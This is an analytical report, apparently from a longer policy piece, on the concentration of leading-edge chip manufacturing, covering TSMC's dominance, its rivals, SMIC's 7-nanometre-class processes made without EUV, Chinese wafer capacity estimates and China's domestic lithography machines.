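Around 2002, more than twenty companies made chips at 130 nanometres, then the leading process. Most designed the chips they made. American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis* (2025) traces how American companies left the leading edge. Motorola gave up its chip business in 2003. AMD sold its fabs in 2008 to the government of Abu Dhabi, which turned them into GlobalFoundries. IBM handed its plants to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and GlobalFoundries stopped at 12 nanometres. Texas Instruments kept its fabs for analogue and other specialised chips and had outside firms make its most advanced designs.

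The main cause was cost. A large fab on the newest process now costs $20–30 billion, and only a company with enormous sales can recover that before the process goes out of date. TSMC calls a plant that handles about 10,000 wafers a month a mini-fab and one that handles more than 100,000 a giga-fab. It describes operating costs as high in a mini-fab and low in a giga-fab. In 2006 a fab needed only 80,000 wafers a month to count as a giga-fab.

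Large fabs make chips more cheaply partly because they lose a smaller share of their output when a machine breaks down. One EUV machine failure halves the output of every layer that needs EUV in a fab with two machines, but cuts it by a twentieth in a fab with twenty, where one or two spare machines can cover the loss. Engineers also find the causes of bad chips by processing wafers, so the plant that processes the most wafers tends to reach a good yield first. TSMC and Intel then copy the successful line, machine by machine, into their other fabs.

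Intel lost volume and came to rely on outside manufacturers for some of its chips. In 2014 it was making 300 to 400 million processors a year, enough to fill several fabs. By 2023 it was selling perhaps 190 to 230 million, fewer than the 262 million or so that one giga-fab could make. It had turned down Apple's request for an iPhone chip and cancelled an early AI chip project. By April 2024 outside manufacturers were making roughly 30% of the silicon in Intel's products, and TSMC was making Intel's most advanced chips.

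Accumulated know-how is harder to price than a fab, and it has not always protected the leader. BCG wrote in 2021 that the United States had led the world in advanced logic technology until 2018. Intel lost that lead within a few years despite its money, staff and decades of experience. But the lead went to TSMC, which already had large fabs and many customers, and nothing in the past twenty years suggests that a newcomer could have taken it.

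The cost of staying at the leading edge is still rising. TSMC plans about $62 billion of capital spending in 2026, enough to build two or three giga-fabs. The Taiwanese analyst Lu Hsing-chih expects at least $93 billion in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026).

### Intel, Samsung and Rapidus

Intel and Samsung beat TSMC to market with 2-nanometre-class chips, although TSMC had begun volume production on its own 2-nanometre process at the end of 2025. Both rivals' chips went on sale in the first quarter of 2026, while the first device with one of TSMC's was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Intel's chip was Panther Lake, a laptop processor made on its 18A process, and Samsung's was the Exynos 2600, for phones. Both firms were making their own designs, and neither launch reduced TSMC's share of contract work, which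 reached a record in the following quarter. The Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949 similarly came well before it reached parity with the United States, though the chipmakers' home countries are allies.

Intel has struggled to persuade other chip designers to use its fabs. It first tried to sell manufacturing to outsiders in 2013, gave up in 2018 and started again in 2021. According to *American Affairs*, customers hesitate because Intel competes with many of them, and they fear that it will put its own wafers first or learn from their designs. Intel has been separating its fabs from its design business to reassure them, and Amazon's cloud division has signed up. Intel's next process, 14A, may not help soon. Chang (2026) reports in *Insight* that it has slipped beyond 2030 and that TSMC's lead at 2 nanometres is widening.

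Samsung has outside customers but struggles with yield. 聯合新聞網 reports that, according to Counterpoint, improving the yield of Samsung's 2-nanometre process remains one of the company's main goals. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 for chips from the fab Samsung is building in Taylor, Texas. *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year* (Tsai, 2026) cites South Korean industry sources who say Samsung's plan to turn the business round by 2028 depends on Taylor running smoothly and on winning more large orders.

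Japan's entrant, Rapidus, was founded in 2022 with heavy government support and aims to start volume production of 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido in 2027. It faces the problems of scale that drove out other companies, and unlike them it has no earlier process to learn from and no established customers. Government money can pay for the building and the machines, but engineers learn to raise the yield by processing hundreds of thousands of wafers, and a subsidy cannot easily supply that volume.

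TSMC's success is the best reason to expect some change. Tsai reports that customers wait more than a year for its 3-nanometre wafers, and SemiAnalysis expects it to fall short of demand for at least two more years. Its revenue is on course to grow by 44% in 2026, and *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes the company as increasingly open about its bargaining power. Customers who have to wait and pay more have a reason to help a rival. American Affairs reported in 2025 that Nvidia and Qualcomm were considering moving a significant part of their 2-nanometre designs to Samsung, but so far the shortage has mostly benefited TSMC.

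### One owner in several countries

Most of the new plants outside Taiwan and South Korea do not increase the number of owners. TSMC began volume production of 4-nanometre chips in Arizona at the end of 2024, and it has a joint venture with Sony, Denso and Toyota in Kumamoto, Japan, where the first fab makes older kinds of chip. An international body that bought TSMC would also get the Arizona fabs. It would have to deal separately with Intel and Rapidus for their fabs.

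The spread to more countries matters for enforcement because a government can take over any plant on its own territory, whoever owns it. When Taiwan and South Korea had all the capacity below 10 nanometres, no other government could have seized any. The strategic balance that the consultants of 1946 sought for atomic plants depends on no country having a complete set, and the United States is getting closer to a complete set for chips. Varadarajan and colleagues expect it to have 28% of capacity below 10 nanometres by 2032, up from nothing in 2022 by their count. They also expect its share of DRAM, the type of memory in HBM stacks, to triple from 3% to 9%. If the United States left the agreement, it would still need optics and EUV machines from Europe, but it could run its existing fabs for some time without them.

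### Forecasts for 2030 and after

The most detailed forecast, by Varadarajan and colleagues in May 2024, covers only the location of capacity, not its ownership. It projects that Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nanometres will fall from 69% in 2022 to 47% in 2032. South Korea's falls from 31% to 9%, as TechSpot's *More than a quarter of advanced chip production* also reports, and Europe and Japan together reach about 12%. Le, in the *South China Morning Post*, gives mainland China's share as 2%. The index by country would drop from 0.57 to about 0.31, but the index by owner would fall much less. If TSMC owned all of Taiwan's capacity and half of America's, it would have 61% of the total.

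The forecast included an Intel fab in Magdeburg, Germany, which Intel cancelled in 2025. In the same year, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion. The OECD's more recent list of planned fabs, which uses the wider limit of 20 nanometres, shows a similar trend to the forecast. The United States would add 0.62 million wafers a month and Taiwan 0.47 million, raising American capacity from 54% to 72% of Taiwan's. Planned fabs are often delayed or cancelled. Yang Ruei-Lin of Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute expects Taiwan to keep its lead until at least 2032, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*.

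Forecasts by owner are scarcer, but arithmetic gives an idea of how far the shares could move. If the world's output of leading-edge processors doubles by 2030 and TSMC's share falls from 90% to 75%, TSMC's output would grow by two-thirds, and its rivals would together have to make five times as much as they do now. Samsung does not expect its recovery before 2028, Rapidus has yet to start volume production, and Intel's next process may come after 2030. A fivefold increase in four years is unlikely, though possible if TSMC's customers become desperate enough.

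## SMIC's 7-nanometre-class chips made without EUV

The 2% share that Varadarajan and colleagues forecast for mainland China matters because China is the chipmaking country least likely to join an agreement. Its biggest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) of Shanghai, cannot buy EUV machines, but it has introduced three generations of a 7-nanometre-class process, called N+1, N+2 and N+3.

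### Three generations since 2021

SMIC has published no roadmap for these processes, so outsiders have had to buy the products and cut open the chips. TechInsights identified N+1 in July 2022 in a Bitcoin-mining machine called MinerVa, according to Liang's *TechInsights confirms Huawei's SoC made by SMIC N+2 7nm node*. Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech* reports that the chip had been shipping for a year by then, and that the first images suggested a close copy of TSMC's 7-nanometre process. TSMC had already sued SMIC twice for copying.

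A mining chip is an easy first product because it repeats one small circuit many times and needs hardly any memory. A fab can therefore sell it before mastering the dense memory cells that other processors need. For this reason TechInsights was cautious, writing in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* only that N+1 "may be leading to a true 7nm process".

In September 2023 Huawei, which had lost access to TSMC in 2020, released the Mate 60 Pro phone with a processor, the Kirin 9000s, that SMIC had made with its N+2 process. TechInsights measured the spacing of the chip's gates, fins and lowest wires and found it finer than in SMIC's 14-nanometre process but coarser than in a 5-nanometre one. Phone processors contain a lot of memory, so the chip established that SMIC was no longer making only simple circuits. It was still a step back for Huawei, because TSMC had made its predecessor,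 the Kirin 9000, at 5 nanometres.

N+3 followed in late 2025 with the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Each generation came about 26 months after the previous one.

### Why one layer needs several passes

*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the finest wires on the Kirin 9030 repeat every 32.5 nanometres. That is less than half the minimum of about 80 nanometres for a single immersion DUV exposure, so SMIC has to turn each printed line into four.

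The fab starts by printing temporary lines 130 nanometres apart, which is easy. It coats them with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. Then it removes the temporary lines, which leaves two thin walls where each one stood, 65 nanometres apart on average. Engineers call this self-aligned double patterning. Reaching 32.5 nanometres in one round would require temporary lines 65 nanometres apart, which the light cannot print. So the fab uses the walls as new temporary lines and repeats the process, which halves the spacing again to 32.5 nanometres. This produces unbroken parallel lines, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them wherever a wire should end.

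If a layer needs one exposure for the lines and three for the cuts, a fab's lithography machines can pattern a quarter as many of those layers a month as they could if each layer needed one exposure.

The self-aligned method avoids one kind of alignment error because the thickness of the film, not the aim of the machine, sets the distance between neighbouring lines. Small errors in the film make the wires uneven instead. Ahmad and Wagner found widths alternating between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres. The cuts still depend on the machine's aim, and a cut that lands 16 nanometres off is halfway to the next wire.

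Small losses at each step multiply. If 99% of chips survive each extra step, 82% survive 20 steps and 67% survive 40. Real losses are less regular. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* notes that flaws in the transistors tend to degrade a chip gradually, while wiring yield can collapse suddenly once alignment errors pass a certain size.

TSMC's move from DUV to EUV gives a rough idea of what SMIC loses by doing without EUV. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips, on its N7 process, with immersion DUV. For N7's successor, N6, it used EUV on up to five layers, according to AnandTech's *TSMC N7 EUV Process Technology in HVM N6 on Track*. TSMC told shareholders in its 2019 annual report that using fewer masks could improve yield and shorten the production cycle for the same products. It was promoting the new process, but one would expect these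 effects from fewer processing steps.

### Two teardowns of the Kirin 9030

TechInsights and SemiAnalysis have both taken apart the Kirin 9030. SemiAnalysis used its report to launch a new laboratory and disparaged its rival TechInsights, so neither firm had reason to favour the other's conclusions.

TechInsights published first, on 11 December 2025, after measuring the chip's structures in cross-section and under a scanning electron microscope. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) concluded that N+3 is a scaled version of SMIC's 7-nanometre process and "significantly less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected "significant yield challenges", mainly because SMIC had packed the wires so tightly with immersion DUV. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* later reconstructed the manufacturing sequence,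 including the full set of lithography masks.

Ahmad and Wagner measured the chip's density in June 2026. They photographed the chip, sliced it along and across the transistors, and imaged the slices with a transmission electron microscope. For comparison, they did the same to the MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. The gates repeat every 57 nanometres on both chips. The rows of standard circuits that make up the logic are 228 nanometres high on N+3 and 240 on N6.

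They turned these measurements into a density with a formula known as the Bohr metric. It combines two common circuits, a simple logic gate and a flip-flop, which stores one bit:

density = 0.6 × (transistors ÷ area of the gate) + 0.4 × (transistors ÷ area of the flip-flop)

N+3 came out at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and N6 at 107.7 million. Their gate spacing is the same, so N+3's 5% lead comes from the difference in row height. This metric describes the densest circuits a process allows, and a whole chip is always less dense. Ahmad and Wagner also took their finest measurements from a few cuts.

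Slices through the chip show whether SMIC used double or quadruple patterning on a layer, but not the wavelength of the light. The evidence that SMIC made the chip without EUV is that it has no EUV machines and the measured patterns match what immersion DUV would leave.

Ahmad and Wagner treat about 138 million transistors per square millimetre as equal to TSMC's 5-nanometre process, N5. N+3 reaches 82% of that density, which fits TechInsights' judgement. It is about 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's 18A, although its finest wires are closer together than the 36 nanometres in Intel's own 18A laptop chip. Intel can space the wires on the front of the wafer more loosely because 18A moves the power wiring to the back. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* adds that 18A has a newer type of transistor and is far more efficient than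 N+3.

SMIC got part of its density from layout. It uses only two fins per transistor, places the electrical contact directly on top of the gate, and leaves narrower gaps between circuits. A chipmaker can gain density from each of these changes only once, and they do little to reduce power consumption. One of Apple's low-power processor cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt to Huawei's 4.5, though some of that gap comes from Huawei's design rather than SMIC's process.

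### About five years behind, and further at the next step

TSMC began volume production of N7 in April 2018. N6 followed at the end of 2020, according to TSMC's annual report for that year.

| SMIC process | Product that revealed it | Product released | Nearest TSMC process | TSMC's volume production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 | MinerVa Bitcoin miner | July 2021 | N7, for a simple chip | April 2018 | 3.2 years |
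| N+2 | Kirin 9000s | September 2023 | N7 | April 2018 | 5.4 years |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030 | Late 2025 | N6 | End of 2020 | About 5 years |

The table overstates the lag by a few months, since a fab starts volume production some time before customers can buy the product. But counting from N6 understates it, because N6 was a cheaper alternative in 2020, when TSMC was already making Huawei's chips at 5 nanometres. By the time the Kirin 9030 appeared, TSMC was starting on 2 nanometres, so SMIC was three process classes behind.

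Ahmad and Wagner describe how SMIC could keep advancing without EUV. A hypothetical N+4, with shorter rows and gates 54 nanometres apart, would match the density of N5, roughly that of most AI chips in 2025. It would probably need quadruple patterning on two more wiring layers. An N+5 would move power wiring to the back of the wafer and reach about 164 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to the faster, less dense version of 18A. If SMIC kept its 26-month pace, N+4 would arrive in early 2028, more than seven years after TSMC's N5. They expect N+4 to take longer than N+3 did, cost more and leave less margin for error. So without EUV, SMIC's lag will probably grow even though its chips keep improving.

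### How many wafers SMIC can process

A lag of five to eight years would not protect an international owner for long if SMIC could make enough of its older chips. The best-known capacity estimate, from SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis calls these figures conservative.

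Other estimates are much lower. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that China's chipmakers were producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). The bank UBS put Chinese capacity at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all chips at 28 nanometres and below, so 7-nanometre capacity must be considerably smaller, as Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* points out.

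Part of the difference between the estimates may be the gap between what SMIC's plants could process and what they do process. That gap could come from machines that are not yet part of a working line. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told analysts in February that the company had bought some key equipment in advance and might not be able to use it that year because the supporting equipment had not arrived. Idle factories do not explain the gap, since SMIC ran its plants as a whole at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. It seems safest to treat 20,000 wafers a month as a low estimate for the start of 2026 and 45,000 to 50,000 as a high one.

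Nikkei's sources said the chipmakers wanted to reach 100,000 wafers a month within one or two years and to add another 500,000 by 2030. Meeting the 2030 target would mean building the equivalent of five TSMC giga-fabs in about four years without EUV. Given Zhao's problem with missing equipment, even 100,000 looks ambitious.

China may be getting a second 7-nanometre producer. Sources told Reuters that Huali, the contract chipmaking arm of Shanghai's Hua Hong Group, was preparing a 7-nanometre process with help from Chinese equipment suppliers, according to TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts "Chinese ASML" by 2030* (2026). Huali was aiming for several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, was already sending it designs for prototypes. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to.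 Huali's planned volume would add little output, but a second company would know how to run the process, and an agreement that monitored only SMIC would miss Huali's production.

Huawei is also equipping fabs of its own. In 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reporting that these fabs might together outproduce SMIC by 2026. That had not happened by August, when SMIC was still the only Chinese company mass-producing 7-nanometre-class logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

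Chinese chip designers are competing for SMIC's 7nm wafers. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) see SMIC's capacity as a more immediate limit on China's effort to replace Nvidia than design skill. Huawei needs wafers for its Ascend AI processors and its phone chips, and Cambricon, which also makes AI processors, depends on the same production lines. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that SMIC was giving AI processors a fairly small share of this capacity because phone chips made better business sense.

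### From wafers to AI processors

The number of AI processors on a wafer depends mostly on their size. For a wafer of diameter d and a chip, or die, of area A, a common approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the wafer's edge. The processor in Huawei's Ascend 910B has a reported area of about 665 square millimetres, so the formula gives 106 − 26, or about 80 dies, on a 300-millimetre wafer. If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for these dies and 40% of them worked, it would make 20,000 × 12 × 80 × 0.4, or about 7.7 million good dies a year.

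SMIC does not publish its yield. Patel and colleagues call it poor, and the Russian site MForum.ru, in MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026), passes on a rumour of 30% without naming a source. The range of plausible results is therefore wide. In millions of good dies a year:

| Yield | 20,000 wafers a month | 45,000 wafers a month | 80,000 wafers a month |
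|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 5.8 | 13.0 | 23.0 |
| 40% | 7.7 | 17.3 | 30.7 |
| 60% | 11.5 | 25.9 | 46.1 |

The larger columns unrealistically assume that SMIC makes nothing else on these lines. Their figures agree with the estimate by Patel and colleagues that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. In the same analysis, Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would yield millions of dies a month. They must have meant millions a year, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of this size. A larger die would lower every figure in the table. At 800 square millimetres, about 65 dies fit on a wafer, and the 7.7 million falls to 6.2 million before accounting for the larger die's lower yield.

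Yield falls with size because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, yield is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A yield of 40% on a 665-square-millimetre die implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 82% of phone processors the size of the Kirin 9030, about 140 square millimetres, would work. One wafer would then hold about 370 good phone chips or 32 good AI processors. This gave SMIC a commercial reason to favour phones. It also means Beijing could quickly raise the number of AI processors by telling SMIC to stop making phone chips.

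These are still only dies. Huawei's 910C uses two of them, and HBM was scarcer than processors when Patel and colleagues wrote.

### Stacked logic and the 1.4-nanometre claim

Huawei says it can make up for SMIC's lag by stacking. In May 2026 He Tingbo, the head of its semiconductor business, announced that by 2031 Huawei's high-end chips should have a transistor density "equivalent to 14 Å (1.4 nm) processes", according to Teletimes International's *HUAWEI Presents the Tau (τ) Scaling Law*. SMIC's shares rose more than 18%. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) noted that mass-producing 1.4-nanometre chips would contradict the industry's belief that chips at 5 nanometres and below need EUV. But Huawei's target is for transistor density, which it can raise without printing finer features.

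The method, called LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two dies bonded face to face. Signals can then cross between the dies instead of running along wires across the chip, which saves time and power. The first chip to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in September 2026 in a folding phone. By Huawei's figures, transistor density rose from 155 million per square millimetre on the Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 million on the 9050 Pro, and the new chip's graphics section does the same work on 58% less power.

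Huawei counts transistors differently from Ahmad and Wagner, who put N+3 at 113 million per square millimetre. It also divides by the area the stack covers rather than the total area of its dies. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* gives the area of each of the two new dies as just over 120 square millimetres, against about 140 for the earlier single die. On those numbers, the new chip has about 32% more transistors on 70% more silicon, so each square millimetre of silicon holds about 119 million transistors, fewer than before.

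Some of the power saving also comes from using more silicon. The section that runs AI models is 150% larger than before, so it can do the same work at a much lower clock speed. The extra wafer area is a serious drawback for a country short of advanced wafers. Smaller dies yield better, which offsets some of the extra wafer use if the fab can test them before bonding.

A teardown by the Chinese review channel Geekerwan found mainly memory and input-output circuits on the lower die, with most of the computing on the upper one. AMD already sells processors with memory stacked in a similar way. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* cites one reader of the die photographs who thinks SMIC made the upper die on N+3 and the lower one on the older N+2. Because Huawei puts the chip only in its most expensive models, he suspects that the yield of the finished stack is low.

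The brokerage Bernstein calls the method an underestimated breakthrough that has cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three. In *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, TechInsights finds "little new here" and draws attention to cost and heat. Both views can be right, since a known technique can still help a company that cannot shrink its transistors.

Huawei's roadmap reaches 215 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030 and jumps to 295 million in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner think the jump implies a third layer of logic, some use of EUV, or much finer printing with immersion DUV. Huawei's rivals can stack logic too. Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's way of counting to AMD's MI450X, an AI processor that stacks a TSMC 2-nanometre die on a 3-nanometre one, and got 460 million for 2026. Huawei may well reach its number for 2031, but that would still be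 well below the density available to TSMC's customers five years earlier.

AI processors are also harder to stack than phone chips because they give off far more heat, and the heat from each die has to escape through the other. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an AI processor until the Ascend 990, around 2030.

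## The lithography machines China has built so far

SMIC makes its 7-nanometre-class chips on immersion machines from ASML, and export controls limit how many more it can buy. China is therefore trying to build its own lithography machines. By late 2026 a state-owned company was supplying a handful of immersion DUV machines to Chinese fabs. A secret laboratory in Shenzhen had a machine that produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. A start-up had also exhibited an EUV light source, at best a fortieth as powerful as the ones ASML now ships. Most of the evidence comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and much of the rest from the manufacturers.

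### What a fab needs from a lithography machine

Engineers can call a prototype a success once it prints a pattern. A fab needs a machine that prints the same pattern on thousands of wafers, quickly and without long stoppages. A simple formula gives the number of finished wafers that a set of machines can support:

wafers a month = machines × wafers an hour × hours in the month × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer

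Uptime is the share of the month in which the machine is running. Suppose a 7-nanometre-class wafer needs 40 immersion exposures. A machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 75% of a 720-hour month makes 108,000 exposures, enough for 2,700 finished wafers. Five such machines would support 13,500 wafers a month, and twenty would support 54,000, which is more than the high estimate of SMIC's capacity at the start of 2026. A machine that exposes 100 wafers an hour and runs 40% of the time supports only 720 wafers a month, and five of them support 3,600. The number of machines is therefore a poor guide to output unless their speed and uptime are also known.

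The formula leaves out yield, which depends partly on overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places each exposure on top of the last. Overlay is especially important in multi-patterning. According to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, the wafer stage in ASML's newest EUV machines positions the wafer to within less than a nanometre and corrects itself 20,000 times a second.

EUV makes both the light source and the mirrors harder to build. The light-sensitive coating on the wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a weak source means long exposures. The light reaches the wafer by bouncing off about ten mirrors, and even the best EUV mirrors, made of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, reflect only about 70% of it. Less than 3% of the light therefore arrives (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). If the mirrors reflected 65%, only 1.3% would arrive, about the same reduction as halving the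 power of the source. The mirrors must also be extremely smooth. Hardwareluxx's *China präsentiert EUV-Laser-Prototyp* gives a roughness limit of 20 picometres (0.02 nanometres) for the mirror that collects the light in ASML's newest machines.

ASML took a long time to get all of this working at once. It had a working EUV prototype in 2001 and shipped sample machines to customers in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV for commercial chips until 2019.

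### Who builds the immersion machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, sells lithography machines, but they are dry, with air instead of water between the lens and the wafer. In November 2026 it showed a model of a new dry platform at a Shanghai trade fair. Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports the company's claims that several machines are running on the production lines of leading Chinese chipmakers, have supported production of more than 10 million wafers, and operate over 92% of the time. SMEE also says their imaging matches that of foreign machines, while overlay and throughput are still catching up.

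These are the best production figures for any Chinese lithography machine, though they are SMEE's own claims and do not cover the type of machine SMIC needs most. The platform uses light of 365 or 248 nanometres. Even at 248 nanometres, with k1 at its floor of 0.25 and the numerical aperture at its limit of 1 in air, the half-pitch is 62 nanometres, compared with 36 for immersion. A fab can use such machines for the coarser layers of an advanced chip but not for the finest ones. Another Global Times article, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), quotes a Beijing analyst who lists "the mass production of domestically developed lithography equipment" among the signs of China's progress, but its only production figures are for SMEE's dry machines.

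SMEE's earlier record is also mixed. An executive at a Chinese equipment maker told Nikkei Asia about visiting a chipmaker that still could not get its SMEE machine to work properly after a year.

The immersion machines come from a newer group of firms whose relationships are unclear. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up, helped develop the first advanced one. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation based on unnamed sources, describes Yuliangsheng as a spin-off of SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker founded in 2021. The newspaper had earlier reported close technical and business ties between SiCarrier and Huawei, but Huawei has denied any affiliation. Nikkei Asia's sources say that Huawei, SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng are developing immersion machines together and that SMEE has lent Yuliangsheng staff.

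A fifth name, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, appeared in July 2026. The Information, an American technology publication, reported on 27 July that an unidentified state-backed company had started making immersion machines. One anonymous person then told Reuters that the company was Aishengna and that it had absorbed teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Company records partly support this account, showing that Aishengna has two state-owned shareholders and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. It dates from August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has no website and did not respond to questions.

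The Information's sources expected about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Three days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei sfida ASML*, an Italian account of the Financial Times investigation, reports a plan for 12 by the end of the year. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares five machines a year with ASML's 130. Five is under 4% of ASML's output, and 12 would be about 9%.

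News reports call this mass production, but five machines could equally be a trial batch. China has had at least one false start. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, recalls the excitement a few years ago over a Chinese machine that used 193-nanometre light. He has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

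### Trials at SMIC

SMIC is testing Yuliangsheng's machine, and Huawei is testing it on its own production lines. Accounts differ on how far the trials have gone. UDN's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, a Taiwanese summary of the Financial Times report, says that SMIC has tested the machine, which it describes as 28-nanometre, and has produced 7-nanometre chips by multi-patterning. TecnoAndroid describes 7-nanometre production as the goal of the tests rather than a result. Neither reports yield, wafer count or overlay.

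A "28-nanometre" machine can in principle make 7-nanometre-class chips, because the label roughly describes what it can print without elaborate multi-patterning. SMIC's ASML machines use the same light and layer of water as the Chinese machines, but the two differ in how precisely and quickly they repeat exposures. UDN reports that Chinese machines may need several years of testing and adjustment to match the productivity of comparable ASML models. IO+'s *China's own ASML* (2026), which relays The Information's story, describes the Chinese machines as less capable and less reliable than ASML's.

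UDN reports that SMIC still relies mainly on ASML machines for volume production. Yu Chengdong, the head of Huawei's consumer business, apparently told foreign journalists in October that mass production of Chinese chips relies on domestic DUV machines, according to the Russian report *В Китае разрабатываются свои машины для EUV-литографии* (2026). That could be true of some older chips and coarse layers, but for SMIC's 7-nanometre lines it conflicts with both UDN and Nikkei Asia, whose sources had no obvious reason to understate Chinese progress.

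Yuliangsheng's machine is also only partly Chinese. Stanciuc reports that its projection lenses come from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. According to UDN, people in the industry think Yuliangsheng may have bought them second-hand in China. If so, they probably came from older ASML machines or a stock of spare parts, both of which are limited. Dismantling one machine to build another also adds little to the country's total. Second-hand lenses might be enough to build five machines a year, but almost certainly not a hundred.

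Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which is developing lenses that could replace Zeiss's, and in Beijing RSLaser, which is working with SMEE on a laser for a 28-nanometre machine. Almost all lasers for DUV machines now come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer and from Gigaphoton of Japan. TecnoAndroid reports that RSLaser's difficulty is keeping its laser stable, without temperature problems, through continuous shifts. A short demonstration would not reveal this problem.

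The trials may be more valuable than the machines, because a new builder cannot collect the kind of production data that ASML relies on until a fab agrees to run an inferior machine. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei provides the "central orchestrating power" needed to bring together thousands of suppliers and customers. Nikkei Asia found that SMIC and CXMT had both kept using various kinds of Chinese equipment despite significant yield losses. An engineer at Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, said that chipmakers share settings and data from their foreign machines to help local suppliers adjust theirs.

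Chinese chipmakers can be patient because they stocked up on ASML's machines. UDN reports that CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC have enough for three years of expansion. JP Morgan told clients in July that a handful of immersion machines was not the same as machines fit for high-volume manufacturing, whose yield, overlay, throughput and reliability have to be proven over thousands of wafer runs. Nobody has published any of those figures for Aishengna's machines.

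### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported in December that Chinese engineers had completed an EUV prototype early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The story relies mainly on two people with knowledge of the project, who said the machine was producing EUV light and undergoing tests but had not made any working chips. A few others confirmed some details. The Chinese government and Huawei did not respond to Reuters.

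The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor. One of ASML's most advanced machines is about the size of a school bus. The Shenzhen team failed to build one that compact, then made its machine many times larger to get more power. Clean-room space is so expensive that housing such a machine would cost a commercial fab a great deal. A government that wanted only a limited number of chips might accept the expense.

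The team that built it reverse-engineered ASML's design and includes recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, and inside he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light-source technology, now leads a team at a Shanghai optics institute that filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. The two people said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Soviet physicists gained a comparable advantage from espionage after 1945.

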